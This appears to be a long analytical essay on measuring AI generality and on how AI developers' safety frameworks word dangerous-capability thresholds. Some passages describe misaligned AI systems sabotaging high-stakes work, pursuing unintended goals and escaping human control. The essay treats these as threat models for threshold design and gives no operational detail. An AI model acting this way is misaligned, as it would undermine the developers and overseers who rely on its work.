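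Across these data sets, more capable agents were rarely less general. The exception was a set of 419 programs that classified iris flowers, where the result depended on how the researchers measured difficulty. When they measured it by how many of the most similar flowers belonged to a different species, a neural network was the most capable program and a type of decision tree was the most general. When they instead counted the steps a decision tree needed to classify each flower, two other programs took those places. The metric does not depend on other test takers, but someone still has to decide what makes a task difficult.

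### Factor studies of language models

Language models also show a positive manifold, often a stronger one than humans do. Kearns (2026) reviews the early work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered 29 models and found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac then analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 models on seven benchmarks using principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. Their first component accounted for about 80% of the variance.

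More recent studies disagree about how many factors there are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used 60 models and 44 tasks, and split broad factors such as "reasoning" into several distinct skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten popular benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. The second study concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so the choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement.

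The choice of models also matters. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Krakauer points out that something similar happens with AI, since early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. In his analysis of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The drop might mean newer models are more specialised, but four models are far too few to tell.

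Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In his data on 19 reasoning and language tasks, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation remained. A standard factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. When Kearns added model size to the analysis and put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, he found two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%.

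Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. However, the version that changed only the scale, without including size, gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to account for most of the effect. If the strength of a general factor depends this much on how the analyst expresses the scores, "72% of the variance" is not a fact about the models alone.

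### Scales for what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales to rate what a task demands, instead of comparing models with one another. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and features such as how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with written descriptions and examples for every level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

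The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success against each demand, using only questions where no other demand was higher. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. On natural science knowledge, for example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

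Differences in what tests demand can explain results that look contradictory. In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that scored 90.5%, 61.8% and 13.3% on three tests of mathematical reasoning. The third test demands much more reasoning than the first. None of the study's 20 benchmarks measured all of its intended abilities and nothing else. One test of medical calculation mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text.

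To see whether the scales could predict success, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using only the ratings of each question (the 18 demands and how hard the answer is to guess). They measured its accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model they trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

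Those are good results for a predictor that never sees the question. But the unfamiliar benchmarks were also collections of written questions, and few of them reached level 5. The scales don't cover situations such as a security team noticing an intrusion or a laboratory procedure going wrong on the third day. Anyone who wants to predict dangerous capabilities this way would need to add new demands to the scales, which Zhou and colleagues invite others to do.

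### What thresholds can borrow

Zhou and colleagues complain that safety evaluators talk about levels of capability that nobody has defined or put on a scale. With a curve of success against difficulty, a developer could state how often a model succeeds at each level of difficulty, and at which level and success rate a safeguard must follow. The developer need not use the 50% success rate that is conventional in psychometrics. An attacker who can try ten times, with an independent 10% chance each time, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so a threshold for that threat model might need a much lower cut-off.

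Measuring each demand separately would also help. Suppose an attack requires expert knowledge, long planning and the ability to stay hidden, and a model is strong in all but planning. An average score would hide that a single improvement, perhaps from a better scaffold, could make the attack feasible.

Psychometrics also has a stricter standard of evidence. Test designers have to show that scores predict what the test is supposed to measure, in the group it is meant for. For a capability threshold, that would mean checking whether models that do well on the written questions also do well in more realistic exercises.

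Threshold designers cannot infer from a strong general factor that a model will succeed in an untested environment. Correlations describe how scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. Suppose three models succeed at 70%, 80% and 90% of office tasks, and at 1%, 2% and 3% of attacks on defended networks. The correlation is perfect, but the best model still fails 97% of the attacks. If all three failed every attack, their attack scores would not vary, so factor analysis could not use them. That is a serious limitation for thresholds, which often concern things that no model has yet done.

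A defender of general scores can reply that an imperfect predictor may still be useful. A large jump in a general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a warning about dangerous capabilities. With a few results from the dangerous environment, evaluators can estimate models' level of success as well as their ranking. Kearns's data support this. He hid one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' scores on the hidden task to predict the stronger models' scores. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

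The reply is correct but incomplete, because Kearns's errors ranged from 0.08 on a task about reading a table of penguins to 5.88 on one about working out when events happened. Both tasks are short written puzzles from the same collection, and a real attack differs from either of them much more than they differ from each other. A general score is therefore useful for deciding when to run the dangerous-capability tests, but it is a poor substitute for them.

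## Levels of AGI and other graded definitions

A general score is easier to interpret alongside a comparison to people. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed grades of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the point at which a system can do most of the cognitive tasks that people can. These researchers mainly want to track progress, but some also hope the grades will help people judge risk.

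### Google DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and similar ideas. It criticizes many definitions for leaving it unclear which tasks count and which people the system has to match. Its own scheme grades systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance.

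| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Online marketplace for human labour |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
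| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. A model's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

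A system's general level is the level it reaches on most tasks. "Levels of AGI" rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because, in September 2023, they were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks. Excellent results on a few tasks can't raise the general level, just as they can't raise a tail score.

It is unclear how many tasks count as "most". In one passage, a system qualifies by passing the majority of a future benchmark, but in another, the researchers expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks would be a Competent AGI on the first reading but probably not on the second. The paper calls the right share an open research question and proposes no list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of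 AGI definitions, adds that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that these decisions remain tied to the company that wrote the scheme.

The DeepMind researchers also ask for ecological validity, meaning that test tasks should resemble things people do and value, even if such tasks are hard to score automatically. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. They rated it Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write prompts that got the best out of it.

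A capability threshold concerns what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so its tests should combine realistic tasks with serious elicitation.

A separate scale describes how much autonomy people give a system, and ties examples of risk to each level:

- Level 0, no AI: a person does everything.
- Level 1, tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it. People may lose skills.
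- Level 2, consultant: the system does substantial work, but only when a person asks. People may trust it too much, or someone may use it to manipulate them.
- Level 3, collaborator: the person and the system work as equals. People may form one-sided relationships with it.
- Level 4, expert: the system leads, and the person gives feedback or does parts of the task. Many people may lose their jobs.
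- Level 5, agent: the system acts on its own. It may pursue goals its developers did not intend, or help a few people gain too much power.

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still have to choose which level to use. Even when cars can drive themselves, someone taking a driving test will have a reason to use an ordinary car.

### From levels to profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) has since filled in some of the missing detail. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the eight. Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty.

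The result is a profile without an overall score. It leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure separately, and propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They also warn that these tests do not replace testing a system in the setting where it will be used.

The comparison group has also changed, from people skilled at each task in *Levels of AGI* to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 such adults are professional programmers, and that a model writes better code than the other 980 and 10 of the professionals. The model would be at the 99th percentile of the new group, which is Virtuoso level, but at the 50th percentile of professional programmers, which is barely Competent.

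Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) focus on how uneven a model's abilities are in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They treat a model's AGI level as a floor, with spikes of higher ability above it. For each task they calculate a z-score, which is the model's result minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's results vary). On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02.

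Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. The index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, whose z-scores on the two tasks were 2.29 and 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was better at both tasks, so a falling index does not mean that a model has become less dangerous.

The example also mixes two comparison groups. The mathematics score compares the model with people who had qualified for a selective competition, and the visual score compares it with people in general. If both scores compared it with the general public, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably look much more jagged.

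The index caps z-scores at a limit such as 3 so that a few extreme results don't dominate it. But those extremes may matter most for safety. A model far above the cap would get the same score as one slightly above it, even if the task were finding flaws in software.

### Grades for agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the division between narrow and general systems with five grades of generality, above a grade of zero for systems that can't do anything:

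- G.1: one task, such as a single game.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that require different cognitive abilities.
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work.
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks.

They grade three other properties from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without direction or oversight. Goal complexity runs from a single goal the agent pursues directly to goals it generates for itself. Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings, and depends on how much it can change and where it acts. Simulations count least, followed by "mediated" settings, in which people have to carry out the agent's suggestions, and then the physical world.

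| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the four grades separate. They do not name a human comparison group, and although their grades of generality refer to "mastery", they do not specify how well a system must perform to achieve it. ChatGPT-3.5 therefore gets the grade for mastery of several domains, while *Levels of AGI* puts ChatGPT on the lowest level above "no AI".

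The Waymo car shows why generality should be measured alongside other properties. It is less general than either chatbot but has the highest efficacy of the four systems because it acts directly on the physical world, where mistakes can be irreversible.

Efficacy grades are less reliable for judging how dangerous a system's advice is. ChatGPT-3.5 gets an efficacy grade of 2 partly because it affects the world only through people. A chatbot that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon might get a similar grade for the same reason, even though the weapon could do far more harm than a car crash. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the grades are rough and that particular sectors need closer analysis.

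They also point out that giving the same model new tools or memory, or moving it to a different environment, can raise several of its grades. A profile therefore describes a model in a particular deployment, and a regulator who relies on it has to recheck it when the deployment changes.

### Ten domains with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems with a single percentage. It defines AGI, which corresponds to a score of 100%, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

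Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs.

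Each of the ten domains counts for 10% of the total score and contains narrower abilities. Long-term memory retrieval, for example, is scored out of 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. GPT-5 earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations.

The next table shows two models' published scores as a percentage of the maximum in each domain. Newer models have since overtaken both. The last two columns show hypothetical alternatives to equal weights, one for written work and one for projects that last for weeks.

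| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Equal weights | Written work | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
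| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| **GPT-4 total** | | | **27%** | **40.5%** | **17%** |
| **GPT-5 total** | | | **57%** | **77.5%** | **42.5%** |

GPT-5 is more than three-quarters of the way to AGI when the domains are weighted for written work, but less than halfway when they are weighted for long projects. No weighting could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain.

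Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total score could mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but its generality score gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. A system that reasoned perfectly but could not sense or move would score 50%.

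*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averages because an exceptional score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. But a single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% despite the progress between them.

### What "human level" leaves open

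The meaning of "human level" depends on which people AI is compared with. In these frameworks, they range from unskilled people to the top 1% of skilled adults. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists other definitions, including one that requires AI to do better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

The comparison between people and models also depends on what resources each has. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same tools. Morris, Altman and colleagues compare models with unaided people, though they say that testing whole systems with tools would also be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search engine as a workaround that can hide a model's poor memory. That is reasonable for a study of memory, but an attacker won't care whether a correct answer came from the model's memory or from a search. Tests for a misuse threshold should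 therefore let the model use the tools that attackers are likely to have.

Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A test that records only whether the fix works would give both the same score.

Defenders of human comparisons can reply that a rough measure is good enough. The newsletter Import AI (2023) welcomed the DeepMind levels because rough human performance is measurable, and expressed hope that people in policy could adopt them and move on to what to do about AGI.

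Much of this reply is correct. On a single task, changing the comparison group cannot reverse the order of two models, because the one with the higher score beats at least as many people in any group. The order can change when testers average percentiles over several tasks, since a new group may shift the percentiles more on some tasks than on others. Even then, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is broad enough that a new group would not reverse it.

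Thresholds need a cut-off as well as an order, and whether a model passes a cut-off can depend heavily on which people it is compared with, as it did for the model that was at both the 99th and the 50th percentile. A rough human yardstick works well for ranking models and describing progress, but it is too vague to determine when a safeguard becomes mandatory.

A precise comparison group can improve a threshold. If a shortage of skilled programmers holds attackers back, it is useful to know whether a model can replace one. Morris, Altman and colleagues likewise suggest comparing models with expert programmers when the concern is cybersecurity.

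### Why a level is not a danger threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues define dangerous systems separately from AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure. Either could arrive before or after AGI, because a system can be dangerous in one domain while ranking low in generality.

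A system can also earn a high rating without having a particular dangerous capability. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, five of which involve attacking well-defended networks, and a system needs to pass 95 at the Expert level to count as an Expert AGI. A system could fail all five attacks and still qualify by passing the other 95 tasks.

How often a system must succeed also depends on the harm. *On Jaggedness* argues that best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, and worst-case performance matters more when one failure could be catastrophic. An attacker who can keep trying is an example of the first case, and a hospital that relies on a model for diagnoses is closer to the second. A level based on performance across most tasks doesn't measure either kind of performance.

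Morris, Altman and colleagues still see a role for levels in safety. They note that companies use their safety frameworks to look for spikes in particular dangerous abilities, but that a complex attack needs reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. A rise in a model's minimum level across general abilities could therefore be an early warning. This is plausible, since models' abilities tend to rise together, but the researchers say the link between jaggedness and real-world risk needs more study.

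They also suggest that a very jagged system may be less likely to escape human control because it needs people to make up for its weaknesses. This is less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker may be able to supply the skills the system lacks.

### Capability and the autonomy people grant

These frameworks are most useful to threshold designers for distinguishing what a system can do from what people let it do. One company might use a model only to answer employees' questions, while another lets the same model send emails and run programs overnight unsupervised. The model is equally capable in both companies, but in the second it has many more chances to do harm by mistake or in pursuit of the wrong goal.

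Considering both capability and autonomy gives a developer more options when a model crosses a threshold. The developer could keep the model available but remove some of its tools or require a person to approve certain actions. A threshold based only on capability doesn't distinguish between these deployments, and one based only on autonomy could miss a capable model that a customer is about to connect to a bank account.

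Limits on autonomy work only while the developer controls how people use the model. Someone who steals the weights can give the model as much autonomy as they like. Such limits also do little about dangerous advice, because a model can help a novice make a weapon while acting only as a consultant (level 2 on the DeepMind scale), with the novice doing all the physical work.

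## How AI developers word their thresholds

The grades of AGI leave open which abilities are dangerous. AI developers have to answer that question in their safety frameworks.

The companies revise these texts often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) listed it as the newest version on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 2025, and sets two levels for each kind of capability. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no real precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during its development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in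 damage.

The table breaks both companies' thresholds into their parts. A dash means that the wording leaves that part open.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Tools | Targets or defences | Baseline | Cost or resources | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it | – | – | – | – | Potentially catastrophic |
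| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Take a new weapon from design to use | – | – | Best AI models of 2023 | For example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | The AI system | Sabotage | Extensive access to sensitive assets | High-stakes settings, for now mainly AI companies | – | – | Lasting rise in the odds of a global catastrophe |
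| Anthropic: automated research | The AI system | Replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | – | – | Human staff, or progress without much help from AI | Within a factor of 5 of the staff's cost | Threats to international security or the balance of power |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known threat | – | – | Tools of 2021 | – | More terrorist attacks |
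| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or the model alone | Develop a new threat, or produce a new or regulated one | Laboratory equipment, if the model works alone | – | – | – | Possibly millions of deaths |
| OpenAI: cyber, High | – | Automate whole attacks, or the discovery and use of software flaws | – | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole attacks | Existing bottlenecks | – | Many more cyberattacks |
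| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | The model | Find and exploit unknown flaws, or plan and carry out novel attacks | Unspecified tools | Hardened targets | – | – | Catastrophe, for example through military or industrial systems |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Give each researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer | – | – | 2024 | – | Early sign of faster self-improvement |
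| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | – | – | 2024 | – | Risks that grow faster than oversight |

OpenAI has a general rule that its tests should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It need not repeat this in every threshold, so some of the dashes are not oversights. But the column for defences is nearly empty, and none of the weapons or cyber thresholds includes a time limit or a success rate.

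### Help with making weapons

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry describe almost the same person. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while OpenAI requires a basic *relevant* background, so a civil engineer would count for Anthropic but perhaps not for OpenAI. The tasks also differ. A model that helped a novice make but not release a weapon would meet OpenAI's threshold, but arguably not Anthropic's.

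The larger difference is the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic says the model can "significantly help" but does not specify a baseline, so its wording allows a comparison with either 2021 tools or models already on the market. Suppose novices succeed at a laboratory exercise 2% of the time with 2021 tools, 6% with a model already on the market and 7% with a new model. The new model more than triples the success rate relative to 2021 tools, but raises it by only one percentage point relative to the existing model.

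Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most fully specified in the table. It concerns a well-funded team of good scientists that lacks one scarce kind of expert, of whom the world may have only a few hundred. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that expert and take a new weapon from design to use. The baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

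Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to follow the threat model more closely. An earlier version, from March 2025, referred to substantial uplift for moderately resourced state programmes. A threshold based on replacing a person suggests a fairly direct test, in which some teams work on a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model and others work on it with a human specialist. Such a test would probably be small, though, because there are only a few hundred specialists in the world.

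A threshold based on replacing specialists can also miss a model that could not replace a leading specialist but could help that specialist invent something worse. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers this case because it applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also applies to a model that could produce a biological threat without human help once someone had connected it to the right equipment. Each company's threshold would therefore cover some models that the other's misses.

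### Attacks on computer systems

OpenAI's cyber thresholds are the only ones in the table that describe the defences an attack must overcome. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It also reaches High if it automates the discovery and use of flaws that would matter in a real operation, a criterion that doesn't mention defences.

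A model can also reach the Critical threshold in either of two ways. It can use tools to develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Evaluators could easily disagree about what "many" and "hardened" mean. AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, had automated defences but no staff responding to intruders. An evaluator who judges hardening by software alone would call it a hardened target, but one who also expects a security team might not.

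"Without human intervention" is also open to interpretation. When OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in September 2026, it explained in *Path to Astra* that the model could work without a person guiding each step. A week-long attack in which a person stepped in twice would fit that explanation but not a strict reading of the threshold.

Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold. It says its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it deals with other risks elsewhere. A model exceptionally good at breaking into computers would therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI that has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's policy.

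OpenAI has a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The upper two tiers for biology and cyber repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly, but the middle cyber tier adds an actor, "small organizations". The definition of harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in the Preparedness Framework.

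If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from a limit on harm, a much lower limit should produce lower thresholds. OpenAI could answer that a model able to help cause the smaller harm can often help cause the larger one too. That is plausible for infectious diseases but less so for cyberattacks, since many attacks could cost $1 billion without coming close to $200 billion.

### A threshold that depends on use

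Anthropic calls the first column of its table "Capability or usage threshold". The word "usage" matters most for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate" ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

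The same model may have no opportunity for such sabotage when it answers customers' questions, but many when it writes the code that trains its successor. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where AI systems could influence how their successors learn and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It may later apply to governments.

A company can cross a usage threshold without training anything new, by giving an old model more access, and can go back below it by taking that access away. Testing the model alone therefore cannot determine whether the company is over the threshold. Somebody also has to track where the model is running, what it can change and whether anyone checks its work.

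The safeguards Anthropic recommends reflect this. While the risk is only plausible, a developer might argue mainly that its systems are not capable enough to commit sabotage unnoticed. As that becomes harder to show, the developer would also have to rely on limited access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the systems do not tend to deceive people.

OpenAI considers how a model will be used mainly when choosing safeguards. If a model has High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment and safeguards against misuse for external deployment. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model after a major change in how people can use it, such as the release of its weights. This approach gives some of the same protection as Anthropic's wording, but OpenAI requires the extra internal safeguards only if the model reaches a capability threshold.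 Anthropic's wording can also cover a model that has only moderate ability but too much access.

### Automating AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development covers AI systems that could dramatically speed up the work of leading researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now the company assesses only AI research, because it is easier to evaluate and because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats.

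One standard is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of what the staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet this standard, but models that needed $10 billion would not. The standard is demanding, since a model that could do 95% of the work would fall short even if it made research much faster.

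The other way is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect if AI were contributing little to research and the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI was contributing much.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one, and each year's gains multiply those of the year before. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two ordinary years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, and an 18-fold gain would be far too little.

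Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could also describe researchers becoming twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

The difference is large because progress depends on more than researchers' work. Suppose AI tools help researchers improve efficiency 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, while computing power still grows 3-fold. The combined gain is 27-fold, or one and a half ordinary years of progress. For an 81-fold gain, or two ordinary years of progress, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold unless computing power grew faster. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve even the 9-fold improvement, because their experiments may have to wait for computer chips.

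In July, Anthropic also clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have fallen to half that rate without them. The company is looking for the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady rate gives some reason to expect that progress will stay steady. An ordinary measure of uplift would instead compare the actual rate with the rate without AI, so AI would count as having doubled progress.

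Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been difficult to make measurable. The wording also includes a doubling that the company expects but has not observed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on what it expected from future models.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is closer to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, is as large as that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold increase in speed. OpenAI's example is producing a generation of models in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The company would have to sustain the faster pace for several months. If both companies measured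 progress the same way, a developer that produced a generation every ten weeks would meet Anthropic's doubling condition but still be far from OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### Capabilities and outcomes

Developers can also word a threshold as an outcome that a model would cause in the world. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to this wording. Its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The first cyber level refers to harm in the same way.

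Expected harm depends on much more than the model. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The additional expected harm is 20 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 400 deaths a year. If only two groups make the attempt, the additional harm is 40 deaths a year. A laboratory trial could help estimate the rise from 1% to 3%, but not how many groups will attempt an attack.

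Outcome wording covers everything that affects the harm, including defences and routes to harm that nobody thought to list. However, no test can show by itself that a model has crossed the threshold. Two evaluators could accept the same test results and still disagree because one expects more attackers. Some outcomes are also visible only after they have happened. OpenAI uses both kinds of wording in its Critical threshold for self-improvement, where it calls a superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" and a fivefold increase in speed a "lagging indicator". Using both is sensible for any threshold where waiting for the outcome would be dangerous.

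Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. It reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. One scenario is an automated takeover of a company network protected by best-practice security, so Meta specifies the defences. The word "uniquely" makes the highest level hard to reach, because a model might not qualify if attackers could achieve the same result with another tool.

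Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, has a more conventional capability threshold for weapons. A model meets it if it gives a non-expert material uplift, beyond other public research and tools, that would enable the person to "reliably" produce and use a weapon. The word "reliably" at least makes the success rate relevant. Microsoft's framework from the same month sorts models into four levels of risk, from low to critical.

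xAI took a different approach in August 2025. One of its criteria was that a deployed system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is a limit on what the system does with its safeguards switched on, so a very capable model can meet it by refusing. Such a limit is easy to check and useful for a product that stays under the company's control. It provides little reassurance if someone steals the weights and removes the refusals.

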